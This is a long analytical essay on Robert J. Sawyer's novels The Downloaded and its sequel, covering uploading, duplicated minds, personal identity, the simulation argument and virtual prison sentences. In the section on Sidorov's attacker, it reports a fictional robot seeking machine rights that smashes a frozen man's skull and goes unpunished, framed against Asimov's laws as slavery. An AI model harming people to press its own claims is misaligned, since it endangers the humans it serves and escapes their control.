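# Robert J. Sawyer's The Downloaded: uploaded astronauts and convicts in one quantum computer

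## The story and its uploading technology

*The Downloaded* is a science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer. Audible released it as an audio drama in October 2023, and Shadowpaw Press published it in print in May 2024. In the story, an institute in Waterloo, Ontario freezes the bodies of a crew of astronauts and a group of convicted murderers, and runs their minds in a single quantum computer. Both groups wake in their own bodies about 500 years later and find civilisation gone. A sequel, *The Downloaded 2: Ghosts in the Machine*, followed on Audible in October 2025 and in print in May 2026.

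The astronauts and convicts share a quantum computer, but each mind lives alone in its own simulation, and the two groups meet only after they wake. The astronauts' frozen bodies and the computer stay in Waterloo for the whole five centuries. Summaries of the book can leave readers wrongly thinking that the two groups share one virtual world, or that the astronauts go to space and come back.

### Storing body and mind apart

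Letitia Garvey, the astronauts' captain, describes the technology in a line that a NetGalley reader quotes from the novel: "Store the body at sub-zero temperatures; store the mind in a quantum computer". The two are reunited later. Garvey sees this as a solution both for people who want to beat death, as her grandfather did, and for people who have to travel between stars.

In Sawyer's world, cryonic suspension, the freezing of a living body for later revival, does not work on its own. According to a review in Amazing Stories (2024), the novel treats consciousness as an emergent property of a living body, arising from the whole system rather than any single part, and as involving quantum mechanics. A frozen body is for all purposes dead, so the mind departs, and thawing the body will not bring it back. To prevent this loss, before the body is frozen, an upload moves the conscious mind into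 a computer powerful enough to give it a world to live in, and a download later returns it to the thawed body.

A reader on Bookrastinating's page for *The Downloaded* describes the premise as a need to keep a frozen person's consciousness active. The simulated world therefore provides an environment for minds that must stay active for centuries, as well as entertainment for the trip.

*The Downloaded 2* describes uploading from the point of view of Valentina Solomon, one of the astronauts. She lies in a cryo-coffin as its lids close, sees points of light in the dark, and then is in the computer. The technology of 2059 can return a mind only to the body it came from, so anyone whose frozen body is seriously damaged is stuck in the computer. Valentina scoffs when someone suggests that a mind could go into a different body.

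The computer holds information in delicate quantum states that outside disturbance can scramble, which physicists call decoherence. According to a review of the sequel in Amazing Stories (2026), the institute had to secure the machine's power supply, because without power the virtual worlds would decohere and the people in them would be lost. Solar panels on the roof and a few intelligent robots keep everything running.

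### Who uploads, and into what

The astronauts upload because their voyage will take 500 years. They have signed up for a one-way trip aboard the starship *Hōkūleʻa* to colonise Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the star nearest to the Sun. The two dozen astronauts include Garvey, the physician Jürgen Haas, the astrophysicist Jameela Chowdhury and the Russian roboticist Mikhail Sidorov. They know that everyone they leave behind will be dead when they arrive, and Valentina, for one, is glad of it.

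The convicts are in a pilot scheme for a new kind of prison, where a twenty-year sentence passes in ten months of outside time. Roscoe Koudoulian, who committed murder in a fit of passion, enters it to get back to his young daughter, Annabelle. He never agreed to lose five centuries, so waking is much crueller for him than for the crew.

Each of these people gets a silo, Sawyer's word for the private simulated world in which one uploaded mind lives. He consistently describes these worlds as private, calling them "personalized virtual realities" in a Locus interview, *Robert J. Sawyer* (2023), and "private virtual-reality silos" in *Favorite Bit*, an essay about the first novel. In the sequel's opening chapter, Roscoe remembers leaving "our individual virtual silos".

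Astronauts can control their silos. Valentina changes her clothes at will, creates a motorcycle, and switches off simulated nausea with a thought. She can also open a channel to the institute's control room. Any other people in the silo are nonplayer characters, the video-game term for figures the computer controls, and she expects them to have no whims of their own. When she re-uploads in the sequel and meets a man she cannot dismiss with a gesture, she panics, because a silo is not supposed to hold another real person. Haas has made his silo a paradise, and he describes it at such length near the start of the first book that a blogger at Loz Has Her Say lost patience with the description (*94. The Downloaded*, 2024). Roscoe's silo is a prison, and he comes out of it after decades without real human company.

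### The astronauts' clock

A computer that runs a mind can run it quickly or slowly. The institute slows the astronauts' subjective time, which is time as the uploaded person experiences it, so that they do not have to sit through 500 years. In the sequel, Valentina says her time in the computer lasted four subjective years. At that rate, a day in the silo takes 125 days, or about four months, outside.

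The dates in the books allow a slightly better estimate. The crew uploads in 2059, and Garvey wakes in 2548, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Downloaded*. The gap is 489 years, or about 122 outside years for each subjective one. In the sequel, Garvey mentions that she has since kept the computer at 1/120th of normal speed. At that speed, 489 years would feel like four years and a month, so Sawyer probably had the same figure in mind all along. Anyone who stayed in the computer for the seven years between the two stories would have lived through only about three weeks.

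Slowing the computer's clock to 1/120th speed leaves its quantum states less protected, because it runs fewer error-correcting cycles in each minute of outside time. In the sequel, Garvey has to send the machine to Mars through a bombardment of cosmic rays, so she sets its clock back to normal speed, which gives it 120 times as many corrections per minute.

During that second voyage, the computer and the bodies travel on different ships. Sawyer connects them by quantum entanglement, a link between particles that neither shielding nor distance affects. Entanglement is real, but using it to communicate is Sawyer's invention, since in known physics nobody can send a message by entanglement alone.

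### The ship that never left

The astronauts expect to wake near Proxima Centauri, but they learn that nobody ever put their bodies on the ship and that the ship never left, as the Amazing Stories columnist's 2024 review explains. Sawyer confirms this in the sequel, where Marie Dubois, the crew's planetary geologist, calls the Proxima expedition "a mission that never got off the ground". When Garvey prepares a new voyage, Dubois helps install the empty coffins herself to make sure that they are aboard "this time".

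Some reviewers misdescribe the voyage. In AudioFile's review of *The Downloaded* (2024), the characters "return home from an interplanetary voyage". Runté (2024), in *The Downloaded by Robert J. Sawyer*, correctly says that the astronauts have "separate virtual worlds", but wrongly says that their starship is carrying them towards another star in the meantime. Runté was avoiding spoilers and may have meant only the plan as the crew understood it, but people who haven't read the book will think the journey happens.

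### What happens after they wake

The first person to revive looks around at the other cryochambers and sees that someone has broken one open and smashed in the skull of the person inside, Sidorov. Sidorov's mind is unharmed in the computer, but it no longer has a body to return to.

Waterloo is in ruins, with thousands of skeletons. The survivors first suspect a solar flare, an eruption on the Sun strong enough to wreck the world's electronics. Chowdhury has other theories, including that they are all still in a simulation. The real cause was a nuclear war that broke out shortly after the uploading. Comments from readers on Goodreads suggest that a small group was responsible. One mentions a terrorist attack, and another mentions suitcase nuclear weapons and the "actions of a few".

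The only other people they find nearby are Old Order Mennonites, pacifist Christians who farm with horses and use little modern technology. The collapse barely affected them. *The Origins of Robert J. Sawyer’s The Downloaded* traces this idea to Mike Lazaridis, the co-inventor of the BlackBerry phone, who told Sawyer that the Mennonites were "the backup plan for humanity". The novel quotes the remark, and its plot makes it literally true. The Mennonites share their food with the newcomers, and in the sequel the newcomers help on the farms in return.

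One Goodreads reader counts 35 former convicts and 23 astronauts, which fits a crew of 24 with Sidorov missing. The two groups do not get on at first. Another Goodreads reader's hostile review gives the fullest account of their politics. In that account, Garvey calls a meeting to announce that an enormous asteroid is heading for Earth. The meeting turns into a vote for a leader, Roscoe wins, and Garvey is so angry that she keeps the news to herself. One of the crew's doctors argues that the astronauts' votes should count for more because there are fewer of them. Roscoe would prefer direct democracy, but the others want a mayor and he becomes one. In the sequel, Garvey admits that losing to him made her furious, which matches the review on that point.

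The asteroid, which the survivors call Brimstone, is a thousand kilometres wide and comes from outside the solar system. It will boil off the oceans and melt the planet's surface, and nobody on Earth can do anything about it.

Help comes from Mars, where human colonists settled before the war. Over five centuries, their descendants have altered their own genes until they are nearly a new species. Reywan, the Martian the survivors come to know best, is eight feet tall, hairless and blue, and goes by "they" because the Martians long ago merged into a single gender. The Martians have kept the peace among themselves by putting everyone under constant surveillance, and they regard the people from 2059 as violent primitives. According to the hostile Goodreads reviewer, the Martians first decide to let everyone on Earth die, then relent.

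The survivors can either move to Mars and live under a dome on the far side of the planet from the Martians, or leave on the *Hōkūleʻa*, which Reywan offers to refit for a longer voyage. Proxima has proved uninhabitable, so the ship will go to another star, Zeta Tucanae. Both the astronauts and the convicts split over the choice. Twelve of the original crew decide not to go, half of them because they now have children, while the convict Jaxon David Fingerlee, who has spent the book trading film quotations with Roscoe, leaves with Garvey. Roscoe chooses Mars. Valentina has already gone back into the computer, where she can live as a woman. Her vacated body goes to Sidorov, since Martian technology can put a mind into another person's body.

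The Mennonites stay to die with the Earth. In the sequel, Roscoe says they have "all decided" this, in keeping with what the Bible told them to expect. But the Goodreads reviewer remembers that in the first book the doctor tells only two Mennonites about the asteroid, and those two decide for the whole community. Both accounts could be true if the rest heard later, but the point is uncomfortable and the reviewer is right to raise it.

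In a note on *The Downloaded 2*, Sawyer (2026) recalls writing *The Downloaded* with no thought of a second book. He tied up almost every storyline and added an epilogue set centuries later.

### Who attacked Sidorov

The culprit is a robot seeking rights for intelligent machines, according to both the hostile reviewer on Goodreads and the blogger at Counting Star Sheep. Neither names the robot. It had a reason to choose Sidorov in particular, because he was a roboticist and a follower of Isaac Asimov. Asimov, a science fiction writer, devised the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself only when the first two laws permit. A conscious robot under those laws is a slave, and the Goodreads reviewer says the novel goes as far as comparing Asimov to a slave owner.

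Nobody punishes the robot, because the others accept its argument that it has already spent longer alone than any of the convicts. The reviewer found the scene absurd, partly because nothing earlier in the book prepares readers for robots with minds of their own. Sawyer told Locus that he wrote about the smashed chamber before he knew who had smashed it, which may be why the solution seemed to come from nowhere. The leniency is a little easier to understand because Sidorov did not die, though he lost his body and was stranded in the computer.

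### The interviews

The whole novel consists of first-person interviews with one character at a time. For most of the book the questions are omitted, so each section reads as a monologue, a form that also suited recording one actor at a time. According to the reviewer in Amazing Stories' *CLUBHOUSE*, the book at first doesn't explain who is asking the questions or when, then gives hints, and finally provides the answer, which helps to resolve the plot. The interviewer is a Martian, almost certainly Reywan, who by Loz's count first speaks two chapters before the end. In the sequel, Reywan repeats to Roscoe a phrase that Roscoe used to say to his daughter, which Reywan could have learned by interviewing him.

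The characters were talking to a member of the society that would decide whether to rescue them, though they had seemed to be confiding in the audience or leaving a record for history. They therefore had a motive to come across well, which makes Garvey's version of the election and Roscoe's remorse for his crime look a little different.

Several astronauts testify, but Roscoe is the only convict who does. More than one reader complained that the other prisoners hardly appear except to brawl in the background. One of these prisoners attempts a rape. The case for the convicts therefore rests on the testimony of one man, who is gentle, well read and sorry for what he did.

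## Is the uploaded person still the same person?

Personal identity is the question of what makes someone the same person at two different times. It seldom comes up in ordinary life because a person's mind and body stay together. Sawyer separates the two in his characters, and each case is harder than the one before.

### Valentina's two bodies

Valentina Solomon uploaded with a male body and lived as a man for most of her four subjective years in the computer. In the last year she transitioned, giving herself a female body in her silo. Sawyer explains in his essay on the first novel that she took her first name from Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space. When Garvey downloaded the crew, the only body Valentina could return to was the male one.

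The opening chapters of Sawyer's sequel show why she could not stay in her body. She cannot stand the face in the mirror, and her crewmates keep using her old name by mistake. Neither doctor is qualified to operate on her and they have no anaesthetics, but one of them, Chang, still tries to talk her into surgery. The Mennonites' mares could supply a hormone, but her history of blood clots makes taking it too dangerous. After a month she goes back into the computer.

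Roscoe, who falls in love with Valentina that month, accepts her as a woman from their first conversation. He thinks people may need to have lived an uploaded life, as he did, to appreciate that "the container is not the person". The container is the body, and the person is the mind that moves in and out of it. On this view, Valentina was the same woman in her silo and in the institute's cafeteria.

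But containers do matter, or Valentina could have stayed with Roscoe. Whether she can bear her life depends on her body, even though it does not make her who she is. Roscoe's reactions to bodies are strong too. When she first takes his hand, he is startled to feel a man's hand, and he is both relieved and disappointed when she lets go. Seven years later, an accident breaks his spine and kills his wife, the geologist Marie Dubois. Martian technology restarts her heart, and Sidorov urges him to download into her body. In the page Sawyer quotes from this scene, Roscoe refuses because he has "no desire to be trans" himself. He would rather lose the use of his legs than live in a woman's body, so he should understand better than most people why Valentina left.

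### Sidorov's new body

Sidorov makes his suggestion from experience, since he now lives in the body that Valentina gave up. She had always been a registered organ donor and reasoned that she might as well donate "the whole damn thing". One reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* asked why nobody waited to catch Sidorov's attacker first, who might have tried again.

The man now called Sidorov has no living part of Sidorov's original body, not even the brain. If a person is a particular living brain, Sidorov died in his cryochamber, and someone else now has his memories. Nobody in the sequel's opening chapters treats him as someone else. The English philosopher John Locke would have agreed that he is the same person. In 1694 Locke imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body, and argued that the result would be the same person as the prince, though the same man as the cobbler.

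Sidorov's recovery is harder to reconcile with the first novel's theory of consciousness, in which a mind emerges from a whole living body. If so, a different body should produce a different mind. Yet the Martians must be able to impose Sidorov's memories and character on a brain that used to hold Valentina's. A machine that can do this could presumably do it again with another brain, creating two Sidorovs.

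### Valentina meets herself

The sequel does produce second versions of people, but inside the computer. When Valentina uploads again, she finds a naked man in her silo with the body she has just left. He believes it is 29 November 2059 and the voyage to Proxima Centauri has just started. He is a duplicate, a second running version of an uploaded person, with that person's memories only up to an earlier date, so he has not lived through her four years in the computer and has never met Roscoe.

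Valentina recognises him, but he has no idea who she is. She decides not to tell him and says her name is Alanna. She calls him Solly, a nickname from her schooldays, then has to invent a reason for knowing it. When he shrugs, she knows exactly what he means, and stumbles over her pronouns: "the way you — the way I — do".

They are soon fighting over the silo. It changes from her forest glade to the astronauts' training centre in Kyoto because he wants it to. She asks the control room to shut the silo down, and he logs her out. To log back in she must give her user name, but the computer still lists her under her birth name. She tries to say it and can't, though Solly could say it without a thought. Going by the computer's records, he has the better claim to be the person who uploaded in 2059.

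Seven years later, the rest of Garvey's crew upload for the voyage to Zeta Tucanae and meet their duplicates. According to the Amazing Stories review of the sequel, the duplicates are four years younger than the originals, and the crew return four years after their download. In Sawyer's text, however, the crew spent seven years on the ground after their four subjective years in the computer, so they have about eleven years of memories that their duplicates lack.

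Roscoe never meets an earlier version of himself. A Goodreads reader was disappointed not to see the Roscoe who had just committed murder, and it does seem a missed opportunity, since that Roscoe would have served none of his sentence.

### One continuer or two

Roscoe's idea that a person goes wherever her mind goes works while only one Valentina exists, because an upload is then a kind of move. It fails once Solly exists too, since he and Valentina both remember being the astronaut who lay down in a cryo-coffin in 2059. If each of them is that astronaut, they must be the same person. But they are plainly two people, since they are giving the computer opposite orders.

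The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, because they are two people, and it would be arbitrary to say that he is one rather than the other. But it is also odd to say that he has died, since he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked.

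Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person to their future. A person can be continuous in this way with two later people without being identical to both. For Parfit, once we know that Valentina and Solly both continue the astronaut of 2059, and how, there is no further fact about which of them is really the astronaut.

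The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered a way to keep the idea that uploading moves a person. In his theory, a later person is you if they continue you more closely than anyone else does. The theory gives no clear answer here, because Solly is more like the astronaut of 2059, while Valentina has lived longer since then. It also makes Valentina's identity depend on whether the computer is running somebody else.

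The philosopher David Chalmers raised a related worry in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and starts up a digital version of you. You get up and go home, so the digital version is evidently someone else. Now suppose the machine destroys your brain during the scan. It is hard to see how killing you could turn the digital version into you, so this kind of upload looks like death. But Chalmers also gave a more hopeful argument. If engineers replaced your brain with computer parts at one per cent a month, you would not obviously die in any month, and at the end you would be an upload. He said he would be happy to upload gradually but was much less sure about doing it all at once.

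Sawyer's characters upload all at once. In the first book, Chalmers's worry is easy to ignore because the original brain is frozen and nobody is awake in it to object. The duplicates make the worry much harder to ignore. If the download of 2548 had simply moved Valentina out of the computer, nothing of her should have remained there. Yet the computer still had enough to run her as she was in 2059, so it must have copied her at some point. The woman who woke up in Waterloo may also have been a copy, and so may the person who first opened their eyes in the silo.

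### Who lives and who gets a body

The computer does not have room for everyone. According to Amazing Stories, it warns Roscoe that it will lose every mind it holds unless someone deletes the extra people very soon. By then the uploaded people include Roscoe himself, who uploaded because of his injuries, and his daughter Annabelle, whom he had thought dead for centuries.

In his summary, Sawyer describes the duplicates as ghosts whose "continued existence could destroy the last survivors of the human race". This wording implies that the duplicates are not people, since otherwise they would be survivors too.

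In the ending that Goodreads readers describe, the duplicates are the ones under threat. The story reaches what one reader calls "the erasing", by a process known as shredding, although it turns out to be more of a fading away. One reader counts fourteen killings, and another was "shocked and appalled" by what Garvey does. A third thought the older Garvey should have predicted how her younger self would act, which suggests that the younger captain did not wait quietly for a decision. The story then leaves the starship's crew, and the third reader complained of never hearing from them again.

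Parfit's view gives the older versions some support. Valentina remembers nearly everything Solly does, so little of his past would be lost if the computer deleted him, while deleting her would erase her transition and her month with Roscoe. For most of the crew, the difference is about eleven years. But Solly has as much future to lose as she does, and he is unlikely to be comforted that a stranger called Alanna remembers his childhood. Parfit admitted that his view was hard to believe. People who reject it would have reason to hold a lottery, since neither version caused the shortage.

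The reader who counted fourteen killings had a more practical objection, which was that one version of each person could be downloaded into the body they share while the other stayed in the computer. That would cut the load and kill far fewer people. It would also ruin the voyage, because nobody can stay awake for the centuries it takes to reach Zeta Tucanae. Still, Mars was an alternative for at least some of them, and giving up a voyage seems better than killing fourteen people.

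Bodies are also scarce. Annabelle has none, and the child's remains that Roscoe finds in the sequel's first chapter are presumably hers. According to Goodreads readers, Annabelle, who is twelve, downloads into the body of Marie, her father's wife, but comes to see that this cannot work. Valentina then takes the body, and she and Roscoe are together again.

Valentina finally has a living female body, the ending Sawyer says his audience had been clamouring for. Several readers still found it disturbing. One thought Roscoe was "just getting replacement wives", and another complained that Marie had died to provide spare parts for characters who mattered more to the plot. Even a reader who loved the couple worried that Roscoe might call Valentina by Marie's name.

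If the container is not the person, it's hard to say what is wrong with reusing Marie's body. But people also know one another by their bodies, and Roscoe married someone with that face. Consent matters too. Valentina chose to give her old body away, but on the page Sawyer quotes, the men discuss Marie's body without mentioning what she would have wanted. Even Valentina's gift seems less simple once Solly appears, because he remembers that body as his own and expects to wake up in it. She had promised it to Sidorov before she knew Solly existed.

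### Copies in *Mindscan*

Sawyer had written about copied people twenty years earlier in his novel *Mindscan*. As Kirkus Reviews (2005) summarises the plot, Jake Sullivan is a 40-year-old brewery heir with the hereditary disease that left his father in a permanent vegetative state. He pays a company to scan his brain and put a copy of his mind in an artificial body. The copy takes over his life on Earth, and the original has to retire to the far side of the Moon. Doctors there cure him, so he no longer has a reason to give up his old life, but he isn't allowed to go home.

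In *Mindscan*, an agreement made in advance settles who gets what, but it holds up poorly. The original Jake made it when he expected to be an invalid. The death of another customer, the novelist Karen Bessarian, leads to a court battle over whether her copy is a person. According to reviews Sawyer collects in *Review Excerpts*, the lawyers argue about what makes someone an individual and raise the androids' inability to dream.

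Sawyer told *Philosophy Now* that one of his best contributions to the subject was a cross-examination in that trial. A lawyer asks a philosophy professor whether a soul, if there is such a thing, could follow a brain scan into a new body. Sawyer answers that it could, because theologians hold that souls have free will and a free soul can go where it likes. This argument only works if there is one copy. With two, the soul would have to pick one, and nobody could tell from the outside which it had chosen.

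Sawyer raised the legal problems of duplication in *An Interview with Robert J Sawyer (Starmus)* (Bliss, 2016). If engineers can upload him into one android, he said, they can upload him into a million. He then asked, "Who owns his house? Who gets to vote in the election?" Votes would matter in a place as small as Waterloo, where the 35 convicts outnumbered the 23 astronauts. If each astronaut had a duplicate with a vote, the astronauts would have led 46 to 35.

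His solution was a document in which the original person, with a clear mind and the family's agreement, transfers their legal identity to the new version. That might settle who owns the house, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Hōkūleʻa*, because nobody knew in 2059 that there would be duplicates, and both versions of each astronaut would remember signing. Owning the house also would not give one version the right to have the other deleted.

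### Jameela's simulation

All these arguments assume that Waterloo is the real world. Jameela Chowdhury, the crew's astrophysicist, suspects that it is another simulation, which is reasonable to wonder after coming out of a convincing one. The astronauts can no longer change their surroundings by wishing, which shows that they are not in their old silos. But Roscoe could not wish his way out of prison either, so they might still be in a simulation that someone else controls.

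Valentina replies on the night walk when she first takes Roscoe's hand, a passage Sawyer chose as his favourite. She argues that some ideas die out, and people then stop telling stories based on them. Roscoe cites Disney's *Song of the South*, which depends on the belief that slaves were happy. Valentina thinks the idea that the past could have been different may die out in the same way. If so, later people are unlikely to imagine millions of alternative histories, let alone simulate them. Roscoe concludes that Chowdhury must be wrong, and Valentina agrees.

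The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argued that at least one of three things is very likely true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. He did not conclude that the third is true, and Valentina's reply is a reason to believe the second, so she and Bostrom do not disagree.

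The numbers show how much she needs, though. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that survive and run these simulations, and N the average number that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. For the odds to be even, only one civilisation in a million could be interested in running them. Valentina's argument therefore works only if practically every civilisation loses interest in the past.

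She gives little reason to expect that. People who believed that history could only have gone one way might still simulate it to find out what happened. On Goodreads, one reader of the first novel objected to its claim that nobody cares about the past, pointing out that people study history and go to museums. Roscoe himself is a counterexample, since he quotes films from before he was born in almost every conversation.

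The argument persuades him less than Valentina's hand in his, which he decides is "as real as it gets". Chalmers would consider his worry unfounded. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argued that a simulated world is a real one, made of digital processes, and that people can live meaningful lives in it.

### The robots

If a person is a mind and the body only a container, a robot with a mind should be a person too. The robot Penolong, whose name is Malay for "helper", narrates part of the first novel. One NetGalley reader especially enjoyed the commentary on Asimov's Three Laws, while another wondered why artificial minds would be so human and why they would copy the worst of us.

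Sawyer's objection to the Three Laws has changed. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, dismissed them as "cute suggestions" that had made for good puzzle stories. He did not expect anyone to build them into real machines. Artificial intelligence was arriving gradually, so there would be no obvious moment to impose them, and businesses dislike safeguards. The armed forces, which were funding much of the research, wanted machines that could harm people. In *The Downloaded*, the objection is moral, because the laws would enslave any robot able to think.

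By the sequel, Roscoe counts the robots among his friends. When he lists the people he will miss after the *Hōkūleʻa* leaves, he includes Penolong and another robot, Wiidooka, and he is glad they will survive.

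## Serving a prison sentence in a simulation

Roscoe killed a man who had bullied him in childhood and again as an adult. According to David Switzer's 2024 review of the first novel, the state then offered to let him serve his sentence in virtual reality, and he accepted. The other convicts also chose this option, according to Audible's description of the book.

If he served twenty years in an ordinary prison, he would miss the rest of his daughter Annabelle's childhood. In the simulation, the same sentence takes ten months of outside time, so she would still be a child when he got out, and he would have the same body he went in with. He would have gone twenty years without seeing her, though she would have missed him for less than a year.

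### The sentence and the overrun

A twenty-year sentence passes in ten months, so time in the simulation runs 24 times as fast as time outside. A subjective year takes about fifteen days outside, and a subjective hour takes two and a half minutes.

Roscoe is released late. In the opening chapters of Sawyer's sequel, he says his time inside felt like twenty-four years, and Valentina mentions "the excruciating final four after he was supposed to be released". At the prison's speed of 24 simulated years to one real year, four extra years would have taken only two months outside, but about 488 years passed there between the end of his sentence and his download. If his clock had kept running at that speed, he would have lived through another 11,700 years.

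The computer must therefore have slowed him down to one subjective year for every 122 outside, since he experienced four years while 488 passed. The astronauts' clock runs at the same speed, so presumably someone in the control room, or the computer itself, switched the prisoners to the astronauts' setting when their sentences ended. This is an inference from Sawyer's figures, but the match seems too close to be a coincidence.

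A nuclear war strands Roscoe, but a much smaller problem could have done the same damage because simulated time runs 24 times as fast as real time. If the institute had fallen two months behind with its releases, he would have lost the same four years. A prisoner in distress could wait 48 days for help if nobody staffed the control room over a weekend. If a court took six months to overturn a wrongful conviction, the prisoner would already have served twelve years.

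### Inside the prison

Roscoe describes his sentence as time "behind virtual bars", and for years afterwards he enjoys just being able to move around and explore. A reader on Goodreads says Roscoe spent the time studying sociology, watching old films and reading poetry. He evidently remembered some of the poetry, because he recites Robert Browning's "Love Among the Ruins" to Valentina when they part. A NetGalley reader mentions videos that prepare prisoners to rejoin society, and Amazing Stories refers to "a great deal of rehabilitation".

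The speed of the simulation makes ordinary contact with the outside almost impossible. If a visitor took five seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would wait two minutes for the reply, and weekly letters would arrive five and a half months apart. But the prisoners all run at the same speed, so the computer could presumably have let them meet. Keeping them in separate silos stops them from hurting one another, but it also leaves them alone, which Roscoe thinks made him "desperate to form attachments" when he got out.

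Valentina asks Roscoe to upload again so that they can be together, and he refuses. In her stronger moments she believes his explanation, that he cannot face it after twenty-four years inside, but in weaker ones she thinks he didn't love her enough. He goes back only after he breaks his spine. Many of the astronauts would like to go back. They had been alone too, but they could change their surroundings at will. One Goodreads reader found them selfish for preferring their private heavens to helping anyone.

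Roscoe left behind an infant son as well as Annabelle, according to the Amazing Stories review of the sequel. While searching the institute for supplies, he and Garvey find a third cryochamber that neither knew about. Five of its six coffins are empty, and the sixth contains the dried-out body of a child. Garvey sees no point in burying one skeleton when the city has thousands, until Roscoe shouts that this was somebody's daughter. Neither can think why anyone would have frozen a child there, since the institute took no commercial clients.

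The body was probably Annabelle's. If so, she and her father spent centuries in separate silos of the same machine without either knowing the other was there.

### Is it enough punishment?

Retributivists believe that people who do wrong deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. On that view, Roscoe has been punished more than he deserved, because he experienced every day of his sentence and four more years. But an ordinary prisoner also loses twenty years of his lifespan, while Roscoe was supposed to lose ten months. The family of the man he killed might struggle to accept that he could be home within a year.

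The philosopher Rebecca Roache's *Enhanced punishment* (2013) starts from the worry that some prison sentences are too short. She wrote the post for an Oxford University ethics blog on the day a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved and tortured before his death. Each received life with a minimum of thirty years, which she considered "almost laughably inadequate". She later said in an interview quoted by Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* that "a lot of people seem to get out of that punishment by dying".

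Roache discussed several ways that technology could make punishment more severe, including longer lives, robot guards and prisons designed to make time drag. Uploading is the closest to what Sawyer describes. If a computer ran a criminal's mind a million times faster, she wrote, a 1,000-year sentence would take eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation, and the criminal could be out by sunset. At that speed, Roscoe's twenty years would take about ten minutes, but at the speed of Sawyer's prison, 1,000 years would take nearly 42 years.

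She doubted that anyone could ever use uploading this way, because we would first have to know whether it moves a person, kills them or only copies them. If it makes a copy, the prison punishes someone who remembers the crime but didn't commit it. This is a serious worry for Sawyer's prison too, because his novel includes duplicates.

Many people read the post as a proposal. Roache added a note in 2014 saying that she did not advocate these punishments, and The New Atlantis ridiculed her distinction between considering an idea and endorsing it. The magazine's criticism was fair with regard to the post's tone, which presents the technologies as "untapped possibilities". But in her replies to readers, Roache ruled out torture and said that prison should not make a life not worth living.

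One of those readers, David Wallace, pointed out that whips and racks can already make prisoners suffer more, without new technology. Britain doesn't use them because it considers them wrong, so it has already given up on making prisoners suffer as much as their victims did. Roache answered that there may be room for harsher sentences that still fall short of torture. Her answer requires her to say where torture begins, which she admitted she had not done.

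Luke Davies argued in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014) that the technologies would be torture. His clearest case was a drug that speeds up the mind but leaves the world at its usual pace, so prisoners have only their thoughts to occupy them. Sawyer's prison avoids this problem because the simulated world runs as fast as the prisoner does, so Roscoe can watch a film at normal speed. But Davies also objected to 1,000 years of simulated labour, which he thought would do severe psychological damage even without physical risk.

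Anders Sandberg, who was working on a paper with Roache, replied that people adapt to bad conditions better than we expect, although "hopelessness is a killer". Roscoe's experience fits both points. He got through twenty years with books and films, but found the four years after his release date excruciating. He was presumably in the same silo with the same films, but he no longer knew when, or whether, he would get out.

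The length of a sentence is therefore a poor guide to how bad it is, and may not even show whether it does harm. Another of Roache's readers, Owen Schaefer, noted that most prisoners would rather live in prison than die, so extending their lives to punish them might benefit them. The same is true of Roscoe's twenty years, which give him extra experience without aging his body by twenty years. If those years were worth living, the sentence left him better off.

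This also makes the scheme a weak deterrent. It depends on volunteers, so it has to look better to convicts than ordinary prison, and is therefore unlikely to frighten people more. Someone tempted to commit murder might also find it easier to imagine being away for ten months than being alone for twenty years. Roscoe killed in a fit of passion, so he might not have thought about either.

### Do the prisoners reform?

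Sandberg thought that reforming criminals and keeping them away from the public were much better reasons for punishment than retribution, and that neither requires additional suffering. Sawyer's prison is bad at keeping criminals away from the public. A twenty-year sentence there lasts only ten months in the outside world, and prisoners come out as strong as before rather than two decades older, so the public's safety depends almost entirely on whether they have changed.

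Roscoe seems to have changed, or at least to be no danger to anyone. He and Garvey search the institute together because the astronauts don't yet trust the ex-convicts to go alone. When they find a pistol, Garvey takes it because Roscoe hates guns. Soon afterwards, Roscoe wins the election for mayor. The ex-convicts outnumber the astronauts, so he could have won without any astronaut's vote, but seven years later he is still mayor and has married an astronaut.

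It's less clear that prison reformed Roscoe. Amazing Stories notes that some of the convicts had acted out of character and regretted what they did, while others were habitual criminals who enjoyed hurting people. Roscoe was in the first group, which needed reform least. The man who attempts a rape after waking had been through the same kind of programme, and the NetGalley reader who describes the attack concluded that the videos had not rid him of his violence.

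Sandberg suggested that a few very hard cases might become curable with "centuries of good influence". Twenty-four years were not enough for this man, and he probably had little good influence with no real people around. Jaxon David Fingerlee is a more hopeful example. He had killed people, and when he woke he gave a false name, Alan Smithee, the pseudonym that film directors use when they disown their work. After seven years of farming, talking and arguing with other people, he plays a restored guitar at the community's farewell party, and Garvey is taking him on her starship. Those seven years may have done him more good than the silo.

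Much of the first novel is about whether the astronauts can live with the convicts, so one Goodreads reader's complaint that it never explores the ethics of prisons or the treatment of convicts seems too harsh. But the survivors never seriously discuss whether the scheme was a good idea, and their one judgement about punishment is odd. They let off the robot that attacked Sidorov because they count its long solitude as punishment already served, though they have no reason to think it won't attack someone else.

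### The Martians' cameras

The Martians try to prevent crimes instead of punishing them. Switzer quotes the first novel's claim that "privacy can't be tolerated" in any advanced civilisation, because a malcontent could be secretly preparing to release a nuclear or biological weapon. This fear is understandable after a war that a handful of people may have started, and prisons would be no use if such an attack left nobody to run them.

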